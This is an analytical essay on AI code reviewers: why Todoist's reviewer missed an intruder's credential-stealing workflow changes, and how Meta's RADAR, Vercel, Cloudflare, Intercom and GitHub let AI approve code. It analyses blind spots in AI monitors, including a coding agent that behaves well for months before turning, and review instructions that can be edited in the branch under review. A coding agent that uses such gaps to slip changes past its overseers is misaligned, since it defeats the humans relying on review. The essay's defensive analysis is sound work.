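That makes a weak model a less likely explanation for the miss, but doesn't rule it out. To save money, Doistbot also uses open models and a routing system that chooses among models. Salihefendić named a model he thought Doistbot was using, but that doesn't establish which model reviewed the intruder's pull requests.

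### Which step failed

If the reviewer handled the pull requests as normal work, it presumably received the changed lines and produced an ordinary review. The most likely failure is therefore that it read the change and did not recognize it as harmful. This would fit what Yang and colleagues found with ordinary bugs, where agents had usually opened the right file but still failed to identify the problem.

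Without the text of the reviews, this remains an inference. A reviewer can produce a normal-looking review of a pull request while overlooking the lines that matter. It can also detect something odd but leave it out of the review because its developers have instructed it to report only high-confidence findings. Salihefendić's description fits all of these explanations.

The reviewer probably had more than one chance to catch the intruder, since the intruder altered workflows in three repositories. But if the changes were similar, as Cloudflare's nine deletions were, the same misjudgment may explain all three misses.

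Salihefendić says that the improved reviewer now detects exfiltration attempts. If so, the models could recognize the danger once they were told to look for it, which again suggests that they had seen the lines but misjudged them. The evidence is thin, though, because Faisal's article gives no catch rate or false alarm rate for the new check. The check's designers also knew exactly which attack they were trying to catch, and in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, even weak reviewers caught every defective patch when the evidence named the missing branch.

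It is also unclear how much difference a warning from Doistbot would have made, because the published accounts don't establish whether its objection would have blocked the pull requests or whether a person also looked at them. If a colleague did approve them, both a human and the AI reviewer missed the harmful changes.

### Instructions to look for harm

Two results suggest that instructions matter this much. Codex found far more of the problems it was required to find when OpenAI gave it a project's rules in writing, and the models in *Critical or Compliant?* found far more deleted steps when the prompt named the types of error to look for. A reviewer instructed to check conventions and good practice will mostly comment on those, so it can miss a tidy, bug-free workflow that collects credentials.

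A security team could also have thought of the missing instruction beforehand. In September 2025, fourteen months before the Todoist breach, PyPI (2025), which distributes Python packages, described a campaign in which attackers had altered build workflows in many projects to steal the tokens used for publishing packages.

Even so, adding the missing instruction only partly solves the problem. A check for data theft may catch the next attempt at data theft, but it does little against someone who wants to weaken a password rule or corrupt backups. Anthropic's reviewer of shared code has a broader instruction to look for mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. Nobody has to predict the attack to write such an instruction, but the reviewer must work out what the change does, and reviewers fail most often at that step.

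Telling a reviewer to be more suspicious also produces more false alarms. Build workflows routinely use credentials for legitimate reasons, so a reviewer can't object to every change that involves one. Suppose Todoist ran a separate security check on all 4,500 of its monthly reviews, and the check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless changes. It would raise about 45 false alarms a month. If one pull request a year were harmful, the company would investigate about 540 false alarms for each real attack.

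For a company of this size, that might still be worthwhile. Forty-five warnings a month is one or two a day, and if each took ten minutes to dismiss, they would take less than eight hours in total. Limiting the check to workflow files and other sensitive places would reduce that further. But this estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. The most narrowly aimed prompt in *Critical or Compliant?* raised false alarms on half of the sound chains. At that rate, Todoist would have about 2,250 false alarms a month, and its staff would soon stop reading them.

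Under the scoring rule that Trębacz and colleagues use for Codex, a reviewer should report possible theft at a much lower level of confidence than a clumsy function. With a single threshold for both, the reviewer will either send developers too many trivial comments or leave a possible attack unreported. Running the security check separately, with its own threshold and perhaps its own readers, avoids that tradeoff. At Doistbot's average price, a second review of every pull request would cost less than $9,000 a month.

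### The trusted account

On November 29, Salihefendić added that the reviewer was not the root flaw. The attackers had first compromised a developer, so the pull requests came from a trusted account. The company's leading theory is that they did this through an employee's device, but it has not established how they obtained the credential, according to its incident report.

This is a fair account of how the breach began. The theft of the credential came first, and the reviewer did not cause it. Better protection for the account, or fewer permissions for the automated workflows, might have stopped the intruder regardless of what the reviewer did. Todoist has since tightened those permissions, which limits the damage if a reviewer misjudges another change.

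The argument is much weaker as an excuse for the reviewer. The name on a stolen account isn't reliable evidence about a change, and a reviewer is supposed to read the change for evidence that doesn't depend on who sent it. Salihefendić's two remarks are also hard to reconcile. A junior developer would have seen the same trusted name on the pull requests. If that developer would have raised the alarm anyway, the name can't be what made the changes look normal. It also isn't clear that Doistbot took the author's identity into account.

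Attackers often get in through trusted accounts. In the same month, an attacker used an employee's GitHub account at 1Password (2026), the maker of a password manager, to push malicious code to the company's backend services. The code downloaded administrative data about customers. In March, according to Apify's *Security Incident Notification* (2026), an attacker who had taken over an employee's GitHub account inserted malicious code into several branches of the company's repositories. Apify, which runs a platform for collecting data from websites, found no indication that the attacker had affected customer data. A reviewer that checks less carefully when it recognizes the author would be least useful in these cases.

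This matters even more when the author is an AI agent. An agent works through an account its operators gave it, so everything it submits comes from a trusted source in Salihefendić's sense. But plans to oversee such an agent with an AI monitor are based on the assumption that the agent may not deserve that trust.

People can be misled by a trusted author too. In 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. The person responsible had spent years becoming one of the project's maintainers. Freund found the backdoor by investigating why logins were taking about half a second too long, not by reviewing the change. The Todoist breach was also discovered outside code review, when monitoring software detected the new administrator account. By then the intruder had had the account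 records for about four hours.

### Experiments with flaws that people planted

The claim that a junior developer would have done better is a guess about one case. In the best-known experiment comparing people and models on planted flaws, the models did better. For that experiment, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find problems in code that ChatGPT wrote.

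To make the training data, the researchers paid contractors to insert bugs by hand into code that ChatGPT had written. Each contractor then wrote a comment on the bug, as if they had just caught it in a review. The researchers therefore knew what the critic should find. They also tested it on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that an earlier human reviewer had noticed.

The models caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review the code. On ChatGPT's own bugs, people preferred the model's critique to a human's in 63% of cases. The models also reported problems that didn't exist. When a contractor worked with a model, the pair caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer false ones, so the human mainly helped by removing false alarms.

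This is an old result about models far weaker than today's, and it applies only in part to Todoist. The critic was given a programming question and a fairly short answer, not a change to a large company's build system. The contractors inserted the bugs on purpose, but the bugs imitated mistakes, and none was meant to steal anything. The human reviewers were also unfamiliar with the code, while a developer at Todoist would know what the company's workflows normally do and might notice something out of place sooner.

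In later tests with planted flaws, the reviewer usually knows what to look for, which makes the catch rates higher than they would be in a default review. Pushkar and colleagues, for example, told their models which types of flaw to check for. Doistbot had no comparable instruction about data theft.

Anthropic's tests of its Claude Code monitor come closer to testing for deliberate harm. The monitor caught more than 90% of the attacks in each set of transcripts. But it looks specifically for misbehavior, and transcripts show the steps an agent took, which a finished diff leaves out. The results are therefore better evidence about dedicated security monitors than about general code reviewers that happen to come across an attack.

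### Why rates for accidental bugs may not carry over

A reviewer's catch rate is an average over the flaws used to test it. For accidental bugs, a tester can try to choose flaws that resemble the mistakes programmers actually make. Deliberately harmful changes come from a different source, so they may contain different proportions of each kind of flaw.

Even a reviewer with a high average detection rate will miss harmful changes that fall into its blind spot, whether the attackers targeted that spot or hit it by chance.

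An accidental bug usually makes a program do something its author didn't want, so a failing test or a strange result may expose it. A deliberately harmful change can do exactly what its author intended while the rest of the program works perfectly, so it may not produce those signs. The wrong Django patches that Shen and colleagues used were similarly hard to spot without being deliberately harmful. They had all passed the ordinary tests, and even the best reviewer accepted nearly half of them.

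The description of a change is also less useful when the author is dishonest, because the author has no reason to make it accurate. A programmer who makes a mistake generally states the real purpose of the change, so a reviewer can compare the code with that purpose.

Some differences favor the reviewer. To catch an accidental bug, a reviewer often needs detailed knowledge of the project, such as whether a program should allow nine login attempts or ten. But some harmful changes would be suspicious in almost any project, so a reviewer can recognize them without knowing much about the software. If Salihefendić is right that a junior developer would have objected at once, the changes at Todoist were of this kind. A reviewer with the right instructions might catch a larger share of blatant attacks than of subtle bugs.

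Real incidents can't show which effect is larger, because deliberate attacks are rare compared with bugs and companies know only about the ones somebody detected. A team can count the accidental bugs its reviewer missed by waiting for users to report them, as CRBugBench does with bugs found after merging. But users won't report a backdoor that breaks nothing, so a reviewer can miss backdoors without its record looking any worse.

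## Meta's RADAR, which approves low-risk changes without a human

At some companies, an AI reviewer's approval is enough to merge a change, though it was unclear whether this was true at Todoist. In May 2026, Meta described RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which had by then reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them.

Approving changes without a human is a big shift for Meta. Meta (2022) wrote that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception", "diff" being its name for a pull request. It was already worried about reviewers approving changes without really reading them, so it tracked how long they spent looking at changes. In one year since then, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and Meta attributes more than 80% of that increase to coding agents. The changes that people merge have also doubled in length, and fewer changes get a review within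 24 hours.

### Which changes are eligible

RADAR first checks where a change came from. Some changes come from fixed programs that make the same mechanical edit in many files. Once Meta has approved such a program, its changes can skip the AI reviewer. The other changes come from people or from AI bots, some of which follow written instructions called runbooks.

Meta admits a bot to RADAR only if its past changes have been safe and uncontroversial. RADAR checks the last 60 days of a runbook's history, and Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes.

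For RADAR to approve a person's change, the author must have a suitable job or have made more than ten changes in the past year, and must belong to a team with someone on call to handle problems. Automated tests must also be in an acceptable state. RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under US financial reporting law and code that needs extra reviews. For changes by people, it also excludes those with certain phrases or certain configuration files, so some configuration edits always go to a human reviewer.

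### How RADAR estimates risk

The next step is the Diff Risk Score, which predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta (2025) says that a version of its Llama language model produces the score, and that the score has helped the company eliminate major code freezes, periods when developers can't release changes.

Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) describe an early version in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*. They trained a model on past changes labeled 1 if they had caused a severe incident and 0 if they had not. The model received a change's title, the author's test plan and the diff, and its score was the probability it assigned to the label 1. The 10% of changes it ranked riskiest contained 42% of those that later caused severe incidents. For an older statistical model, which used facts such as the number of files changed and the author's experience, the figure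 was 28%.

RADAR turns these scores into a ranking and considers only the safest part of it. The usual thresholds depend on the source.

| Source of the change | AI reviewer reads each change | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Approved fixed program | No | None |
| Runbook with a strong safety record | Yes | Safest 50% |
| Other runbooks and AI bots | Yes | Safest 20% |
| Person | Yes | Safest 5% |

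Each part of the company can set its own thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for bots so much that the score hardly matters, so the AI reviewer does most of the screening.

### What the AI reviewer looks for

The AI reviewer then reads the code and looks for signs that the change is safe or risky. Safe signs include the removal of unused code, reorganization that doesn't alter behavior, better error handling, extra logging and updates to tests. The main risky sign is a change to business logic that calls for human judgment. If the change affects what the program does, the reviewer judges whether it is correct and low-risk enough to proceed. If the reviewer finds even one risky sign, it sends the whole change to a person.

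The AI reviewer can approve a diff only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 across all the changes. This rule is sensible for a system that is supposed to catch everything, because low confidence in one hunk is enough to stop a merge. But it doesn't stop mistakes made with high confidence. Every model in CRBugBench approved the faulty condition in the Selenium pull request, and the threshold would not block such an approval if the model were confident. A score of 8 also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is right 80% of the time.

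Changes that fail at any stage go to ordinary human review. When a bot's change passes, RADAR waits a set time before merging it, and a person can reject it during that time. A human author whose change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterward. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it.

### The reported outcomes

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 (62%) of them. At its peak, it reviewed 25,000 a day. Developers later reverted (undid) RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. Meta had experts examine the incidents, and they apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them.

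Meta published these figures as ratios rather than counts. As a rough guide, Abreu and colleagues recorded 305 severe incidents in 181,052 changes in one part of the company in 2023, or about one in 600. If that is still the rate for other changes, RADAR's changes would account for about 18 incidents.

The rates use all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that it didn't merge. Some of those probably went to human reviewers, and others may never have been merged by anyone, in which case they couldn't have caused an incident. If every incident came from changes that RADAR merged, the incident rate for those changes would be about 1.6 times as high, which is still only roughly one-thirtieth of the rate for other changes.

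With RADAR, the median time spent in review was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. Meta also says that the median time from submitting a change to closing it fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Meta probably means that the other changes took several times as long. Simple changes tend to be quick to review, so RADAR didn't necessarily cause the whole difference.

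Meta also relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and reports that safety did not get worse. However, the incident and revert rates it gives for this comparison are the same overall figures given earlier, not separate figures from before and after the switch, so they can't show the effect of the looser threshold.

### Selection by risk

RADAR selected changes that were already unlikely to be harmful, so the low incident rate doesn't measure how well the AI reviewer catches harmful ones. The comparison group consists of changes that RADAR didn't review, which presumably include changes to the sensitive code that its eligibility rules exclude.

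When the best model that Abreu and colleagues tested sorted the changes in the 2023 data by risk, the riskier half contained 88.5% of those that caused severe incidents. That is about 270 incidents, or one in 335 changes, compared with about 35, or one in 2,600, in the safer half. The safer half's incident rate was therefore about one-eighth of the riskier half's. Both halves had gone through Meta's normal human review, so the difference came from the sorting alone.

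RADAR's ratio of one-fiftieth is more impressive. But RADAR uses stricter thresholds for most sources and excludes sensitive code and unproven bots, all of which should lower the rate further. The AI reviewer may also have contributed, but the published figures are not enough to separate these effects. It is also unclear whether the figures include changes from the fixed programs, which no AI reviewer read.

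RADAR's incident rate doesn't show its catch rate, which is the share of harmful changes it stops. Suppose that RADAR merges about 100,000 changes and ten of them cause incidents. If only ten harmful changes were submitted, the reviewer caught none of them, and its catch rate is 0%. If 100 were submitted, it caught 90, and its catch rate is 90%. The incident rate is the same in both cases. To calculate the catch rate, Meta would have to know how many harmful changes RADAR received.

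Incident counts also leave out harm that nobody noticed, such as a security hole that no one has used yet. Meta acknowledges that developers may fix a fault without declaring an incident. The risk score has the same gap because its training data labels a change as safe if no one traced an incident to it. If a kind of harm never appears in the incident records, the score will not be trained to flag it, and the outcomes will not show the problem.

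### No incidents in n changes

Even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty. If each change independently has a chance r of causing an incident, the chance of seeing no incidents in n changes is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance has dropped to 5%. For small r, (1 − r)ⁿ is close to e⁻ʳⁿ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is the rate at which rn = 3:

upper bound ≈ 3/n

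For example, a team that has merged 3,000 changes with no incidents can rule out incident rates above about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A rate of one in 1,000 would still be possible, and at RADAR's peak volume, with about 62% of reviewed changes merged, it would mean roughly 15 incidents a day.

The bound also assumes that the changes are independent and that people notice every incident, and both assumptions are doubtful here. A runbook can produce 2,000 similar changes in a day, so 3,000 clean changes may come from only two or three runbooks and be weak evidence about the next one. If people noticed only one harmful change in ten, the bound on the rate of harm would be ten times as high, at one change in 100.

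*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how Vercel, a web hosting company, uses a model to label each pull request as high or low risk and automatically approves the low-risk ones. Developers reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped human review. The simple formula (3/671) gives an upper bound of 0.45% on the revert rate, and the slightly more cautious one that Vercel used gives 0.6%.

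Vercel also compared these 671 pull requests, none of which were reverted, with 513 low-risk ones that people did review. This makes its comparison much fairer than Meta's. Two of the reviewed pull requests (0.39%) were reverted. Vercel correctly concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference, but the test was too small to detect a modest one. If the real revert rate without review had also been 0.39%, there would have been about a 7% chance of seeing no reverts in 671 pull requests. A slightly higher rate would also fit the data.

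The groups may also have differed. The 513 reviewed pull requests make up 43% of the total, the share that Vercel says engineers chose to have reviewed. Engineers may well have asked for a review when they were less sure of their work. Randomly assigning low-risk changes to the two groups would have avoided this problem.

According to Vercel, the model sorts changes by risk and doesn't look for bugs. Its revert rate is therefore mainly evidence that changes to things like styling and documentation rarely need to be undone. It is weak evidence of an AI reviewer's catch rate.

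### Other deployments

Published deployments differ a lot in how much authority they give the AI. At the telecom equipment maker Ericsson, the AI only gave advice. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that gave a model the changed lines and the function around them. When experienced developers assessed its reviews of ten pieces of code, they made six positive comments, eight neutral ones and ten negative ones. Nine developers then used the tool for 15 days, and four said it saved them time.

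In another test, the tool also found planted bugs in all 15 pieces of code, but Ramesh and colleagues say these bugs were fairly easy to catch. With such a small sample, the result is also compatible with a miss rate of up to about 18%. The models were from the Llama 2 generation and much weaker than current ones, so the results mostly show how cautiously companies started.

Cloudflare's reviewer can approve a change or block it. Cloudflare says its "bias is explicitly toward approval", so a change with one warning normally still gets through. In its first month, the system handled 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests), and engineers overrode it on 0.6% of them. That suggests it rarely blocked work that people urgently wanted to ship, but the override rate doesn't measure how many flaws it let through. Cloudflare says the system doesn't replace human review, and that its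 AI reviewers often struggle with a change's effects on other systems and with faults that depend on timing.

According to *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer service company Intercom, AI approves more than 19% of the pull requests in the company's two main codebases with no human reviewer. Separate agents check different aspects of each change, such as whether the code matches its stated purpose, and the system does not approve large changes. A pilot on just over 100 pull requests had no reverts, which only rules out a revert rate above about 3%.

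Intercom also reports that developers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates compare changes by author rather than by reviewer, and people may have been writing the harder changes, so the rates can't show that AI approval is safer than human approval.

GitHub has now made AI approval widely available as a public preview, which is off by default. An approval from its AI reviewer, Copilot, can count toward the number a project requires before merging, according to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 1, 2026). Administrators can limit the feature to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. Where the feature isn't enabled, Copilot still gives its opinion on whether the change is ready, but that opinion doesn't count toward the required approvals. The announcement gives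 no catch rate.

A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. If a project also allows Copilot to approve these pull requests, the same product could both write a change and approve it. GitHub says Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review, so an edit to those instructions affects how that edit is reviewed. Administrators may therefore want to exclude instruction files from automatic approval.

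An AI reviewer can approve a change without reading every file. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), an update from November, describes a list of "Files not reviewed" in each review overview, with the reason for each. Cloudflare filters out some generated files before its reviewers see the diff. GitHub's update also lets users report when they disagree with Copilot's opinion on whether to approve, which could help GitHub find mistakes, but only those that users notice.

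### The case for automatic approval

The best argument for automatic approval is that the human review it replaces is often superficial. Before Vercel's experiment, people approved more than half of pull requests without a comment, and approved 18% in under five minutes. A lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since many changes are fine. But Salesforce describes reviewers approving changes after only a superficial review when a thorough one takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Intercom argues that people no longer have the time or mental capacity to review the volume of code that AI writes.

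People also miss many bugs even when they review properly, as CRBugBench and older studies found. At Vercel, the only rollback that involved an incident came from a change that the model had labeled high-risk and a person had approved. Intercom says that people had approved all the product changes that caused its past outages. This shows that human review sometimes fails, but because people used to approve every change, it doesn't show that AI review fails less often.

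Automatic approval can also free people to examine important changes more closely. At Vercel, the wait for a first review of large, high-risk pull requests fell from 24.7 hours to 9 hours. Reviewers raised security concerns in 27% of reviews of high-risk changes, up from 6%. These results are consistent with reviewers having more time, though something else may have changed at the same time. A company that can quickly undo mistakes may reasonably accept a slightly higher rate of small faults in return.

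### The case against

Sorting changes by risk can fail before any review starts. Vercel's model labeled 93% of changes affecting data integrity and 92% of security changes as high-risk, so the other 7% and 8% counted as low-risk. Some of those may have been harmless, and Vercel separately requires human review for protected files. But without such a rule, some of the changes that most need human review would not get it.

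The AI reviewer may also add little protection. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), one company's model reviewed patches that another company's model had written for 12 issues, and the author model then decided how to respond. In all 40 completed runs, the first and final patches had the same result on the hidden tests. The study is small, and patches that already passed could not improve their result, so it doesn't show that AI review is useless. But the finding is consistent with the Django test by Shen and colleagues, in which even the best reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

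Besides catching flaws, code review helps people learn about each other's code, and Meta accepts that automatic approval reduces this learning. It considers the tradeoff favorable for now because the changes RADAR approves are so simple, but says this may change as the system takes on more.

The case is weakest for deliberately harmful changes. RADAR relies heavily on a source's past record, which is a reasonable way to predict accidents. That record gives much less protection if an intruder has taken over a trusted account, as at Todoist, or if a coding agent behaves well for months and then stops. A good record can also include harmful changes that nobody noticed, and Meta gives runbooks with good records a looser risk threshold.
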